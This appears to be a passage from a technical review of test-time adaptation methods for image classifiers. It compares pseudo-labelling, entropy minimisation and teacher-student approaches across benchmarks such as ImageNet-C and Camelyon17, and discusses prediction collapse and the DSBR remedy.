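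Liu and colleagues then retrained the student on only the images it was most confident about, using a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels. This improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. With a biased teacher and balanced unlabelled data, these images came almost entirely from the majority group, and nearly all had correct labels. Although the retraining discarded most of the minority images, it improved accuracy on the worst group, by 32% in relative terms on Waterbirds but by less than 4% on two other datasets. Selecting images by confidence worked well here because the teacher mostly mislabelled images the student was unsure about.

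### Random and systematic errors

Purely random errors are much easier to tolerate. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to write Python programs, rewarding it when a program passed a set of tests. They then flipped some test results at random, so the model was sometimes rewarded for a wrong program or not rewarded for a correct one. This experiment is not test-time adaptation, because the tests took the place of true labels, but it isolates the effect of random errors in the training signal.

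Their theory predicts that the outcome depends on

$J = \Pr[\text{reward}\mid\text{correct}] - \Pr[\text{reward}\mid\text{wrong}]$

Training should help if $J$ is positive and hurt if it is negative. When pseudo-labels replace rewards, $J$ equals $\epsilon_0+\epsilon_1-1$, the denominator in the correction that Stable Feature Boosting uses.

The untrained model solved about 13% of the validation problems on its first attempt. After training it solved 20.8% with perfect rewards, 18.6% with $J=0.7$, and 16.0% or 14.6% with $J=0.3$, depending on whether the errors were all rejected correct programs or all accepted wrong ones. With $J=0$ accuracy hardly changed, and with $J=-0.1$ it fell to 0.16%. Rad and colleagues suggest that noise changes only the speed of learning when $J$ is positive, but their runs stopped after two passes through the data, too early to confirm that noisy training catches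 up.

Pseudo-labels that are better than chance do not guarantee this if their errors follow a spurious feature. On the digits of Eastwood and colleagues, which had two balanced classes and colours that agreed with the label 60% of the time, self-training lowered the ordinary model's accuracy from 61.4% to 59.9%. In the failed run of Chen and colleagues, which had ten classes, 72% of the initial predictions were correct. In both cases $J$ was positive on average, but probably negative for the images whose colour was associated with the wrong class.

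*SloMo-Fast* (2025) also planted random errors, flipping up to 40% of the pseudo-labels from one of its teacher models during adaptation. Its accuracy fell more slowly than that of several other methods, including Tent and CoTTA. The method uses the labels to compute an average representation of each class. Random flips pull all these averages towards the middle, which may leave their relative positions intact. Labelling dark normal patches as tumour would instead pull the tumour average towards dark normal tissue, so the test is weak evidence of how the method handles that kind of error. *Safe-Subspace Pseudo-Label Refinement for Source-Free Graph Domain Adaptation* (2026) points out that pseudo-label errors after a domain shift result from the mismatch between the domains and are not random.

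### From planted biases to ordinary images

Planted biases are simpler than most real ones. The coloured digits have one spurious feature, which the researchers know. Eastwood and colleagues turned off the part of their training that makes shape and colour independent given the label, because their colouring method already guaranteed that independence. But a new scanner can change colour, sharpness and contrast together, and some of these changes may affect how the nuclei look.

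*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which plants shortcuts in text, points out that earlier experiments with planted shortcuts treated them all as one type. It separates features generated from the label, such as a colour chosen to match a digit, from selection bias, where some combinations of label and feature are more likely to enter the dataset. The CelebA and Waterbirds experiments involve selection bias, but the comparison across eleven domains covers only colours that depend directly on the label.

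Eastwood and colleagues also tested Stable Feature Boosting on PACS, a set of images without a planted bias. PACS contains seven kinds of object in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The model trains on three of these styles and is tested on the fourth. Adaptation raised the method's accuracy by 2.1 to 2.9 points in each style, compared with about 18 points on the digits. Ordinary self-training changed accuracy by less than one point on photographs, paintings and cartoons. On sketches, the hardest style, it lowered the ordinary model's accuracy from 65.4% to 63.1% and the invariant model's from 65.6% to 62.9%. The standard errors after self-training were 3.1 and 4.9 points, so these losses could be due to chance.

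On Camelyon17, the tumour dataset, adaptation made almost no difference. It raised Stable Feature Boosting from 89.8% to 90.3%, while the ordinary and invariant models both scored 90.2% without adapting. Eastwood and colleagues argue that their method should be expected to help only where an invariant model beats an ordinary one, and here the two were equal. The lower learning rate and early stopping had already raised the ordinary model by about 20 points, compared with the 0.5 points gained from adaptation.

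## Benchmark comparisons of self-labelling and teacher-labelling

Published comparisons usually show that test-time adaptation raises average accuracy, often by ten percentage points or more. Most of them use artificially corrupted photographs, and researchers often use the test labels to choose a method's settings. Both practices tend to make the reported gains larger than a hospital with unlabelled slides should expect.

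### ImageNet-C

Much of this evidence comes from ImageNet-C (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), which applies 15 kinds of corruption to the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The corruptions fall into noise, blur, weather effects such as fog, and digital effects such as heavy compression. Each has five severity levels, which makes 75 corrupted versions of the validation set (*Curvature-Aware Zeroth-Order Optimization for Memory-Efficient Test-Time Adaptation*, 2026). Four more kinds of corruption are available for tuning.

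The original score, the mean corruption error (mCE), is a model's error on each corruption divided by the error of AlexNet, an early image network, and averaged over all corruptions and severities. An mCE is therefore not an error rate. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (Rusak, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) reports a large network with an mCE of 22.0% and an error rate of 17.1%.

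Studies of adaptation often report only the plain error rate at severity 5, as *From Inference to Adaptation* (2026) still does. At that severity, ResNet-50, a standard network with normalisation layers, misclassifies about 82% of the images, compared with about 24% of undamaged ones.

*Tempora* (2026) describes a common protocol in which the method receives batches of 64 images in random order, all with the same corruption, and restarts from the original model when the corruption changes. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* calls such tests "mild", as opposed to "wild" tests with shifting class frequencies, single-image batches or mixed corruptions.

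The mild conditions suit methods that replace normalisation statistics. The same program corrupts every image in a batch, so new statistics can remove much of the change. Each batch also contains a random mix of classes, so the statistics contain little information about any one class. In the comparison by Rusak and colleagues, replacing the statistics of a ResNet-50 lowered its mCE from 76.7% to 62.2%, and Tent lowered it to 53.5%. Replacing the statistics therefore achieved about 63% of Tent's improvement without any learning from the model's own predictions.

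Reporting only the highest severity also enlarges the gains. Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022) introduced CoTTA in *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* and tested it on CIFAR10-C, which applies the same 15 corruptions to CIFAR-10. At severity 5, CoTTA cut the error from 43.5% without adaptation to 16.2%. When the severity rose and fell between 1 and 5, it cut the error from 24.8% to 10.4%, a gain about half as large. Tent's error was 20.7% at severity 5 but 30.7% in the second test, which was worse than no adaptation. The second stream was also longer, which may explain Tent's failure.

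### Early results for self-labelling

Rusak and colleagues showed that self-labelling helps many kinds of network. It lowered the mCE of an ordinary ResNet-50 from 76.7% to 50.5%, of a ResNet-50 already trained on distorted images from 53.6% to 41.7%, and of the strongest network available to them from 28.3% to 22.0%. A network trained on 3.5 billion images gained nothing from new normalisation statistics, but pseudo-labels lowered its mCE from 51.7% to 40.9%. A network with a different type of normalisation layer hardly benefited, and entropy minimisation made it slightly worse.

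Their best method on ImageNet-C uses hard pseudo-labels with a loss that tolerates some wrong ones:

$\ell = \frac{1-p^q}{q}$

Here $p$ is the model's current probability for the pseudo-label and $q$ is a constant between 0 and 1. The gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p^q$. With $q = 0.5$, a label with a probability of 4% has a fifth of the influence it would have under cross-entropy. A label with a probability of 81% keeps 90% of its influence whether or not it is right, so the loss offers little protection against confident mistakes.

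They used labelled images from the four reserved corruptions to tune the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, then kept those settings for everything else. Tuning alone lowered the mCE of entropy minimisation from Tent's 53.5% to 51.6%. A hospital could copy this procedure only if it had labels for images with similar damage.

Despite the gains, both entropy minimisation and pseudo-labelling eventually collapsed if training went on for too many passes. Calibration also worsened, with the average gap between confidence and accuracy at severity 5 rising from 2.9 to 18.7 percentage points.

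Rusak and colleagues also built a harder test, ImageNet-D, from paintings, clip art, sketches, infographics and quick drawings. The unadapted ResNet-50 often predicted the style instead of the object, labelling many clip-art images "comic book", infographics "website" and sketches "envelope". Adaptation reduced its error on sketches from 82.0% to 73.0% but increased it on quick drawings from 99.2% to 99.8%. Better starting accuracy evidently did not guarantee a better outcome. On infographics, adaptation raised the strongest network's error from 77.9% to 94.3%, while the ordinary ResNet-50's error fell from 89.6% to 85.1%.

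### Results from 2025 and 2026

In *When Test-Time Adaptation Meets Self-Supervised Models*, Han, Park and colleagues (2025) compared older and newer methods on a vision transformer, a more recent type of network. They ran the model through all 15 corruptions at severity 5 in sequence, without resetting it. They also tested three transformers that had learned their features from unlabelled images. To turn these into classifiers, they averaged the features of labelled ImageNet images in each class and assigned each new image to the class with the closest average. The table gives error rates in percent.

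| Method | Trained with labels | DINO | MoCo | iBOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 55.8 | 69.2 | 76.5 | 68.0 |
| Tent | 51.0 | 67.3 | 76.6 | 67.5 |
| CoTTA | 54.8 | 71.1 | 78.2 | 68.0 |
| SAR | 45.2 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 67.1 |
| AWS | 39.4 | 53.0 | 69.5 | 48.1 |

SAR extends Tent by skipping uncertain images and favouring solutions that are stable under small changes to the weights. AWS, Han and colleagues' own method, pulls together the features of images with the same predicted class and penalises features that move away from those of the starting model. It also learns from the predictions of a classifier built on those original features. On the model trained with labels, AWS recovered about 42% of the accuracy lost to corruption.

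Han and colleagues ran three searches over AWS's settings on the test data, and 39.4% is the lowest error in each. This figure probably understates AWS's error slightly, but even the worst setting in those searches gave 43.8%, well below Tent's error. The errors are also averages over corruptions, and results vary widely between them. Tent cut the error on low-contrast images from 91.4% to 72.8%, which accounted for about a quarter of its total gain.

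The older methods barely helped the three self-supervised models, and CoTTA made two of them worse. Han and colleagues found that, at the same entropy, these models' predictions were less reliable, so making them more confident was more likely to reinforce mistakes.

For ResNet-50, *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) lists 54.8% as the best published error at severity 5, from a teacher-student method called RMT. Rusak and colleagues reached 54.6% in 2021, but in a different test, where they adapted to each corruption separately and could go through the images several times.

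### Teachers that average

CoTTA's teacher is a second copy of the model. It starts with the same weights as the student, the copy in training, and then follows it slowly:

$\theta^{t}_n = \beta\,\theta^{t}_{n-1} + (1-\beta)\,\theta^{s}_n$

$\theta^t$ and $\theta^s$ are the weights of the teacher and the student after $n$ updates, and $\beta$ is usually 0.999. Averaging cancels fluctuations between updates, so the teacher's labels are steadier and often more accurate than the student's. But if the student drifts steadily, relying slightly more on the stain with every batch, the teacher drifts the same way about 1,000 updates later. The original weights' share of the average halves every 693 updates and falls to 1% after about 4,600.

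CoTTA also averages predictions over 32 copies of an image, each with random changes to colour, position, blur and noise. This protects against mistakes that depend on an accidental detail, such as a few noisy pixels, but not against mistakes that persist across all the copies. CoTTA makes the copies only if the original model has low confidence in its prediction for the image. If that model confidently labels a dark normal patch as tumour, CoTTA does not apply this averaging to the patch.

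Wang, Fink and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time on CIFAR10-C at severity 5. New normalisation statistics alone reduced the error from 43.5% to 20.4%. Averaging the weights brought it to 18.3%, averaging predictions over altered copies of each image to 17.4%, and resetting a random 1% of the weights after each update to 16.2%. The new statistics accounted for about 85% of the total improvement. The altered copies may have helped more on this benchmark than they would on others, because random noise is one of its corruptions.

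In one set of tests on ImageNet-C, CoTTA's error was 63.0%, compared with 66.5% for Tent and 82.4% without adaptation. Han and colleagues found that Tent did better than CoTTA on a vision transformer, where CoTTA gained only one point.

### Teachers that stay fixed

A teacher whose weights are frozen cannot learn the student's new mistakes. In *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026) replaced averaged teachers with a frozen copy of the original model. In most of their experiments, this copy still adapts a little because it computes new normalisation statistics for each batch.

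The first experiment used CoTTA's training loss without its other safeguards. On the standard ImageNet-C sequence, accuracy was 18.0% without adaptation, 27.3% with an averaged teacher and 28.8% with a frozen one. Over 20 repetitions of the sequence, average accuracy was 7.9% with the averaged teacher and 31.3% with the frozen one. The standard sequence is evidently too short to show this difference.

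On the repeated sequence, by contrast, the full CoTTA method was less accurate with the frozen teacher than with the averaged one (35.4% versus 52.8%, with batches of 64 images). Sójka and colleagues attribute the loss to the frozen teacher's limited ability to learn about the new domain. Raising the learning rate could also still reduce accuracy when the teacher was frozen. On repeated CIFAR10-C, where the unadapted model was 56.5% accurate, a tenfold increase in the learning rate lowered CoTTA's accuracy from 56.0% to 10.3%. With the frozen teacher, accuracy fell from 68.3% to 51.9%.

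Rusak and colleagues had found a similar trade-off over short runs. On the tuning corruptions, their method lowered the mCE from 69.5% to 49.2% when it renewed the pseudo-labels after every step. When the original model supplied the pseudo-labels throughout, as a frozen teacher, the mCE fell to 54.0%, a reduction about three-quarters as large.

Sójka and colleagues split each student update into the step that true labels would have produced and an error caused by wrong pseudo-labels. With a frozen teacher, these errors do not build on one another, but they can still all push the student in the same direction. If the original classifier mistakes dark normal patches for tumour, its frozen copy trains the student to make the same mistake with every batch.

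An image-text model such as CLIP could supply labels from a different source. CLIP was trained on images and their captions, and it classifies an image by comparing it with written descriptions of the classes. It was not trained on the training hospitals' tumour labels, so it cannot have learned the link between stain and tumour from them. It may have learned other misleading links from the captions, and it may share some of the student's mistakes for other reasons, such as blurred nuclei being hard to recognise. Freezing CLIP would prevent it from acquiring new errors but would not correct existing ones.

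Yan and Wang (2026), in *Progressive Subset Selection and Cascaded Consistency for Unsupervised Vision–Language Model Adaptation*, start from a vision–language model and use a running average of the student as the teacher. The student and teacher are identical at first, so they share the same initial mistakes. Yan and Wang warn that even confident predictions may be wrong after a domain shift. They begin with the images whose top class leads the runner-up by the widest margin, with the same maximum number from each predicted class, and gradually add more. Their method was more accurate than the unadapted model on several datasets, though other methods did better on some of them.

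Filters of this kind still select many images that the model has misclassified. *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) examined DeYO, a leading method that trains only on images that pass a reliability filter. Across four datasets, the model's prediction was right for only about 60–70% of the selected images. On ImageNet-C, DeYO selected about 14% of the images, and about 9% of all images were both selected and correctly classified. The paper's own method also looks for predictions that are probably wrong and trains the model to be less certain of them.

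### The Pitfalls study

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation*, tested ten methods under the same conditions, across a wider range of shifts than most earlier comparisons. To estimate what each method could achieve with well-chosen settings, they used the true test labels to choose the settings. Each method took up to 50 training steps per batch, or 25 on large datasets, and they kept the version of the model that did best on that batch.

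They ran this procedure both episodically, returning the model to its original weights after every batch, and online, carrying its changes forward. For the online runs, they also searched over learning rates and numbers of steps. Without that search, using the true labels to choose the best version of the model for each batch raised accuracy at first but soon lowered it, because the version that fitted one batch best was often a poor starting point for the next. The online results are therefore estimates of a method's potential, not strict upper limits.

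On small photographs with added noise, Tent's accuracy ranged from 14.5% to 73.7%, depending on the learning rate and the number of steps per batch. At a learning rate of 0.005, it was 73.3% with one step and 33.7% with five. The accuracy of SHOT, which makes individual predictions more confident while keeping the predicted classes varied, ranged from 9.7% to 74.1% across settings.

The starting model mattered too. Zhao and colleagues adapted many versions of one network, saved at different points in its original training. Versions that were more accurate on corrupted images before adaptation were generally more accurate afterwards, and SHOT made some of the least accurate ones worse. Networks trained on strongly distorted images started out more robust and were still the most accurate after adaptation, though they gained little from it.

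In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues isolated prediction bias by keeping a network's well-trained features but retraining its last layer on data in which some classes were much more common than others. When the test data had the same uneven class frequencies, Tent cut the error from 12.6% to 7.0%. When all classes were equally common, the error was 76.1% without adaptation, 80.1% with Tent and 67.4% with SHOT. Neither method repaired the skewed last layer, even though the features were good.

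The next table shows percentage error rates by type of shift. For Waterbirds, it gives the error in the worst group. Tent and SHOT keep their changes from one batch to the next.

| Shift and dataset | No adaptation | New statistics | Tent | SHOT | T3A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption, CIFAR10-C | 44.3 | 27.5 | 21.7 | 21.0 | 40.3 |
| Corruption, ImageNet-C | 82.4 | 72.3 | 61.9 | 62.4 | 83.1 |
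| Newly collected photographs, CIFAR10.1 | 12.8 | 19.0 | 17.9 | 14.8 | 12.5 |
| Image style, Office-Home | 39.2 | 39.6 | 37.6 | 35.5 | 35.7 |
| Image style, PACS | 39.5 | 27.6 | 22.7 | 17.8 | 31.0 |
| Spurious colour, Colored MNIST | 85.6 | 83.9 | 84.3 | 89.7 | 88.1 |
| Spurious background, Waterbirds | 29.1 | 38.1 | 24.2 | 27.0 | 22.3 |
| Strong label shift, CIFAR-10 | 5.5 | 64.5 | 62.2 | 30.0 | 9.6 |

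Tent's largest gains were on the corruption benchmarks and PACS. On newly collected photographs it raised the error by about five percentage points, even though Zhao and colleagues had chosen its settings using the true labels. Under label shift, recomputing the normalization statistics was enough to reduce accuracy severely, because a few classes dominated each batch. Methods that process images one at a time avoided most of this loss.

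Colored MNIST has two classes, so random guessing would give a 50% error, and every method did worse. Test-time training, whose side task doesn't use the model's own class predictions, had the lowest error at 67.1%. SHOT's error rose to 89.7%, close to the 90% expected of a model that follows colour alone if colour misleads nine times in ten here, as it does in the similar domain that Eastwood and colleagues tested.

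The Waterbirds results look more encouraging, but Tent's depend heavily on the protocol. Its worst-group error was 24.2% when it kept its updates between batches and 37.7% when it reset to the original model after each batch. Zhao and colleagues conclude that Tent and SHOT may help on this dataset only with an impractical method of choosing their settings. T3A and test-time training improved the worst group more consistently.

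CoTTA's online error on ImageNet-C was 94.4% in this study, against 63.0% in the paper that introduced it. The starting errors were the same, so the starting model is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap. The procedure for choosing steps may have worsened CoTTA's results, or the two implementations may have differed.

### Choosing settings without target labels

In *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024) measured how much accuracy remains when settings are chosen without the full set of test labels. They tested seven methods on five datasets, with batches of ten images. Most methods had eight candidate settings of learning rate and momentum, a term that carries part of each update into the next. The candidates did not include leaving the model unchanged.

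They compared several rules for choosing among these candidates:

- Source accuracy picks the setting with the highest accuracy on labelled source data after adaptation.
- Transfer uses the best setting from another labelled benchmark.
- Consistency picks the setting whose predictions change least when the image changes slightly.
- Entropy picks the setting with the most confident predictions.

The next table gives percent accuracy on ImageNet-C, where the unadapted model scored 18.0%. EATA is a version of Tent that skips uncertain or repetitive images and keeps important weights from changing much. AdaContrast combines pseudo-labels with a loss that compares altered copies of images. MEMO adapts to each image separately and then resets.

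| Rule | Tent | EATA | AdaContrast | MEMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All test labels | 31.4 | 36.0 | 33.3 | 25.0 |
| 100 test labels | 30.3 | 32.3 | 31.8 | 23.6 |
| Source accuracy | 28.0 | 28.9 | 33.3 | 24.2 |
| Transfer | 31.1 | 14.6 | 31.8 | 23.9 |
| Consistency | 29.8 | 23.4 | 3.9 | 24.4 |
| Entropy | 1.5 | 2.0 | 33.3 | 22.6 |

When settings were chosen using all the test labels, EATA was the best method and gained 18 points. Selection by source accuracy kept 61% of that gain and selection by consistency kept 30%, while the transferred setting left EATA less accurate than the unadapted model. Tent kept 75% of its smaller gain with source accuracy and 98% with the transferred setting. EATA had twice as many candidate settings as Tent, so choosing among them with test labels had more opportunity to improve its result.

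Choosing settings by lowest entropy worked very badly for Tent and EATA, which already train to minimise entropy, because the setting with the lowest entropy may be one where the model has collapsed. Choosing by consistency failed in a similar way for AdaContrast. Cygert and colleagues therefore suggest using a measure that the method doesn't optimise. Even this became unreliable in longer runs, where the setting that did best in a short test could ruin the model.

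MEMO lost little accuracy under any rule, probably because a bad update affects only one image. But it was about ten times slower than the other methods, and its best accuracy on ImageNet-C was the lowest of the four.

A hundred labelled test images were usually enough to choose a setting within one percentage point of the best. An accuracy of 30% measured on 100 images has a standard error of about 4.6 points, but comparisons between settings are more precise because all settings are tested on the same images. A setting with 2% accuracy is also easy to reject.

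On DomainNet-126, where the shift is from photographs to other image styles such as sketches, six of the seven methods were less accurate than the unadapted model, which scored 54.7%, even when their settings were chosen using all the test labels. Small batches were probably part of the reason. Sójka and colleagues found that changing only the normalisation statistics lowered accuracy on this dataset to 49.6% with batches of ten, but only to 54.4% with batches of 64.

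## Stress tests in which predictions collapse onto a few classes

Tent can end up giving almost every image the same label when test conditions are harsher than those in standard benchmarks, or when the model adapts for much longer. This collapse often develops from a prediction bias that the domain shift caused before adaptation began.

### Conditions that trigger collapse

In *Adapt in the Wild*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested three harsher conditions on ImageNet-C at the highest severity: images sorted by class, all 15 corruptions mixed together, and images arriving one at a time. An ordinary ResNet-50 was 18.0% accurate without adaptation. With Tent, its accuracy was 2.1% when images were sorted by class and 0.1% when they arrived one at a time, which is no better than guessing among 1,000 classes.

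All three conditions distort the normalisation statistics. A one-class batch is unrepresentative, a single image gives a poor estimate, and the averages of a mixed batch fit none of its corruptions well. *Label Distribution Shift-Aware Prediction Refinement for Test-Time Adaptation* (Jang and Chung, 2024) analyses the effect of uneven classes with a toy model that subtracts the batch mean. In a two-class version, the classes are centred at 1 and $-1$, with the boundary at 0. When the classes are equally common, subtracting the mean removes only the shift that all images share. When 90% of the batch belongs to the first class, it also subtracts 0.8, which moves that class from 1 to 0.2. Many images of the common class then fall on the wrong side of the boundary. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, replacing the statistics was worse than not adapting when the most common class was 100 times as frequent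 as the rarest.

Some networks avoid this problem by computing the mean and standard deviation within each image. Niu and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 of this kind, which uses group normalisation, and a vision transformer, which uses layer normalisation. Both were more stable, but they could still collapse. The ResNet was 30.6% accurate without adaptation. With Tent, it was 22.0% accurate on class-ordered streams, 21.5% on single images and 13.4% on mixed corruptions. Even with random order and one corruption at a time, Tent lowered its accuracy to 25.1%.

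Tent raised the transformer's average accuracy on class-ordered streams from 29.9% to 47.3%, but accuracy fell from 15.8% to 7.7% on images with snow and from 26.3% to 12.0% on images with frost. When each model went through all 15 corruptions in class order without a reset, accuracy with Tent was 2.3% for the transformer and 0.4% for the ResNet.

### Long runs and periodic resets

The usual long test joins the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions into a sequence of 750,000 images. Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) suspected in *RDumb* that this was too short and built a benchmark, Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC), with 7.5 million images per run. Each image has two corruptions, one of which slowly fades as the other grows. They balanced the two so that an unadapted ResNet-50 keeps roughly the same accuracy throughout, about 34%, 17% or 2% depending on difficulty. A fall in accuracy during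 a run is therefore due to adaptation, not harder images.

The table compares published methods with RDumb, a very simple method that restores the original weights every 1,000 steps. Between resets, RDumb trains like ETA, which is EATA without the penalty on changes to important weights. Accuracies are percentages for a ResNet-50 with batches of 64 images.

| Method | Standard sequence | CCC easy | CCC medium | CCC hard |
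|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| New statistics only | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

Press and colleagues use "collapse" more broadly than most, to mean that an adapted model becomes less accurate than the original. By this definition, six of the seven published methods that train the model collapsed on at least one level of the new benchmark. ETA and CoTTA had looked safe on the standard sequence. RDumb uses the same loss as ETA but adds resets, which raised accuracy on the medium level from 1.1% to 38.9%.

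EATA was the exception on only some networks. On a vision transformer at the medium level, its accuracy was 38.5%, compared with 42.0% without adaptation and 50.2% with RDumb. EATA beat RDumb on two of nine networks, by less than half a percentage point each time.

Press and colleagues used labelled images from the four reserved corruptions to choose the reset interval of 1,000 steps. Sójka and colleagues object that one interval is unlikely to suit every stream, and that accuracy drops sharply after each reset because the model has to adapt again. Resetting also limits only how long the damage lasts, so a model that collapses after 200 steps would give useless predictions for the next 800.

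### Clusters that tighten and then drift

Entropy minimisation often helps at first and does harm later. In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) investigated why, first testing whether it helps because confident, correct predictions guide the rest. Adapting a model with Tent on noisy photographs raised its accuracy on other photographs with the same noise by 12.4 percentage points. When they used the true labels to remove the 45% of training images that the model had initially classified correctly, accuracy still rose by 10.5 points. It rose by 7.9 points even when they removed all images whose true class was among the model's ten most likely guesses.

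Press and colleagues' explanation is that entropy minimisation acts on groups of similar images. The network represents each image as a list of numbers, called features, and images of the same class tend to have similar features even when the model mislabels them. Training pulls these groups into tighter clusters. Over 50,000 steps, they measured how well separated the clusters were and how far the cluster centres lay from the average features of each class in clean images.

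The clusters became better separated in more than 98% of cases, both while accuracy was rising and while it was falling. They stayed close to the clean class averages at first but later moved away, and accuracy fell most where they moved furthest (a correlation of $-0.79$). Tent keeps the final classifier fixed, so a cluster that drifts far enough can end up in the region of another class. The number of steps before accuracy peaked varied between datasets, so no single stopping point suits them all.

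### From a biased start to a single answer

In *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (June 2026), Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues argue that the problem can start earlier, when the shift itself pushes one class into another's region. They trained a ResNet-50 with group normalisation on data from one Camelyon17 hospital and adapted it to others by entropy minimisation. They also adapted an ImageNet model to corrupted photographs. The table shows the percentage of each model's predictions that fell in one particular class.

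| Shift | Class | True share | Predicted before | Predicted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 2 to hospital 4 | Normal | 49.8 | 62.8 | 52.4 |
| Hospital 2 to hospital 5 | Normal | 49.6 | 85.0 | 100.0 |
| Gaussian noise, severity 3 | Christmas stocking | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Fog, severity 5 | Geyser | 0.2 | 25.5 | 99.3 |

At hospital 5, the adapted model classified every patch as normal and so missed every tumour. It labelled nearly every foggy photograph a geyser, possibly because fog looks like steam. At hospital 4, adaptation instead nearly removed a prediction bias, reducing the share of normal predictions from 62.8% to 52.4%.

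The starting model's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the two classes) was 92.2% at hospital 4 and 64.2% at hospital 5. Given the predicted shares, the hospital 5 figure implies that the model recognised about 99% of normal patches there but only 29% of tumour patches. About 42% of its "normal" predictions there were therefore wrong, compared with about 2% of its "tumour" predictions.

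Nielen and colleagues attribute the collapse to features moving relative to a fixed decision boundary. During training, normal and tumour patches form separate clusters on either side of the boundary. At hospital 5, the shift moves most of the tumour cluster across the boundary and into the normal cluster. Entropy minimisation then pushes every patch further from the boundary on its current side, so the misplaced tumour patches move deeper into the normal region.

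Normal and tumour predictions also push the shared weights in opposite directions. Suppose the only adjustable number is an offset added to every patch's score, and every prediction pushes it equally hard. If 85% of predictions are normal and 15% are tumour, the net push is $0.85 - 0.15 = 0.70$ towards normal. As the offset moves, more patches are classified as normal, so the next push is larger. Real networks have many adjustable weights and can also separate the clusters, which may be why the smaller bias at hospital 4 shrank instead of growing.

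The evidence for merged clusters in this study is mainly two-dimensional plots of the features, which can distort distances. *CAMA* measures the effect directly in models such as CLIP. For CLIP, adding Gaussian noise to small photographs raised the average cosine similarity between the features of different images from 0.79 to 0.92, where 1 means the features point in the same direction. Across 15 corruptions, those that made the features more alike also reduced accuracy more (a correlation of 0.91). Tent collapsed on six of the seven models tested. On the streams where it collapsed, it gave the same label to between 61% and 96% of images on average, although each class made up only 10% of them.

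*CAMA* also contains a proof that sufficiently similar features lead to a dominant class. If every feature vector lies within a distance $\varepsilon$ of one direction, and the class closest to that direction leads the next by $\rho > 2\varepsilon$ in cosine similarity, the average probability of that class is at least

$1 - (K-1)\,e^{-(\rho-2\varepsilon)/\tau}$

where $K$ is the number of classes and $\tau$ a scaling constant. But the condition is very strict. A mean similarity of 0.92 corresponds to a typical distance of about 0.29, so the lead would have to exceed 0.57. CLIP's similarities for different classes usually differ by much less, so the proof describes a more extreme state than the one measured.

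Nielen and colleagues call prediction bias the root cause of collapse, but a strongly biased model usually also has low accuracy, so comparing hospitals 4 and 5 cannot separate their effects. Their remedy provides a better test because it changes the influence of the bias while keeping the same starting model.

### Giving each predicted class equal influence

The remedy, Distribution Shift Bias Reduction (DSBR), gives every predicted class the same total influence on the update. Let $s_k$ be the share of patches that the model currently assigns to class $k$, and $p(x)$ the distribution of the target inputs. Nielen and colleagues define a balanced version of this distribution in which each predicted class has a share of $1/K$:

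$p^*(x) = \frac{p(x)}{K\,s_{\hat y(x)}}$

Here $\hat y(x)$ is the predicted class of $x$. The model receives patches from $p$ and not from $p^*$, but it can still compute the average loss under $p^*$ by multiplying each patch's entropy by $p^*(x)/p(x)$. The weight of a patch is therefore

$w(x) = \frac{1}{K\,s_{\hat y(x)}}$

With two classes at 85% and 15%, the weights are $1/(2\times0.85) = 0.59$ and $1/(2\times0.15) = 3.33$. Each class then has a total weight of one half, and the net push is zero in the example with a shared offset.

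A tumour patch misclassified as normal still moves in the wrong direction, but it has less than a fifth of the weight of a patch classified as tumour. At hospital 5, this favours the more reliable predictions, since about 98% of tumour predictions are correct, compared with 58% of normal predictions. Because the model uses the same parameters for every patch, the patches still classified as tumour can then pull similar misclassified patches back to the tumour side of the decision boundary.

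A single batch may contain too few images to estimate each class's share of the predictions, particularly with 1,000 classes. DSBR therefore keeps a running average, normally 90% of the old estimate plus 10% of the share in the current batch. Without this average, the method would have no effect beyond a constant factor when each batch is a single image, because the predicted class would always make up 100% of the batch.

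### Medical results

Nielen and colleagues tested DSBR on four medical image datasets. Camelyon17 provided 20 pairs of hospitals, with one hospital in each pair used for training and the other for adaptation. Histopantum contains tumour patches from four types of cancer, MammoBench contains mammograms, and GliomaMRI contains 1,146 brain scans with three tumour subtypes. They measured accuracy after adaptation, on images held out from it, because average accuracy over the whole stream can hide a late collapse.

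The table gives balanced accuracy in percent, first for a ResNet and then for a vision transformer. ROID, one of the rival methods, blends the adapted weights with the original ones, gives more influence to unusual predictions, and corrects the outputs for class frequencies.

| Method | Camelyon17 | Histopantum | MammoBench | GliomaMRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 87.4 / 87.0 | 86.6 / 87.1 | 59.4 / 54.4 | 42.9 / 37.2 |
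| Tent | 87.9 / 87.4 | 88.5 / 87.4 | 58.8 / 54.4 | 44.3 / 37.4 |
| SAR | 87.4 / 87.0 | 86.6 / 87.1 | 59.4 / 54.4 | 44.2 / 37.2 |
| ROID | 94.8 / 94.3 | 87.2 / 88.0 | 56.6 / 54.5 | 44.4 / 38.2 |
| DeYO | 92.7 / 93.5 | 76.1 / 87.9 | 60.9 / 55.2 | not applicable |
| DSBR | 96.5 / 95.6 | 89.9 / 88.8 | 62.7 / 55.2 | 44.0 / 36.5 |

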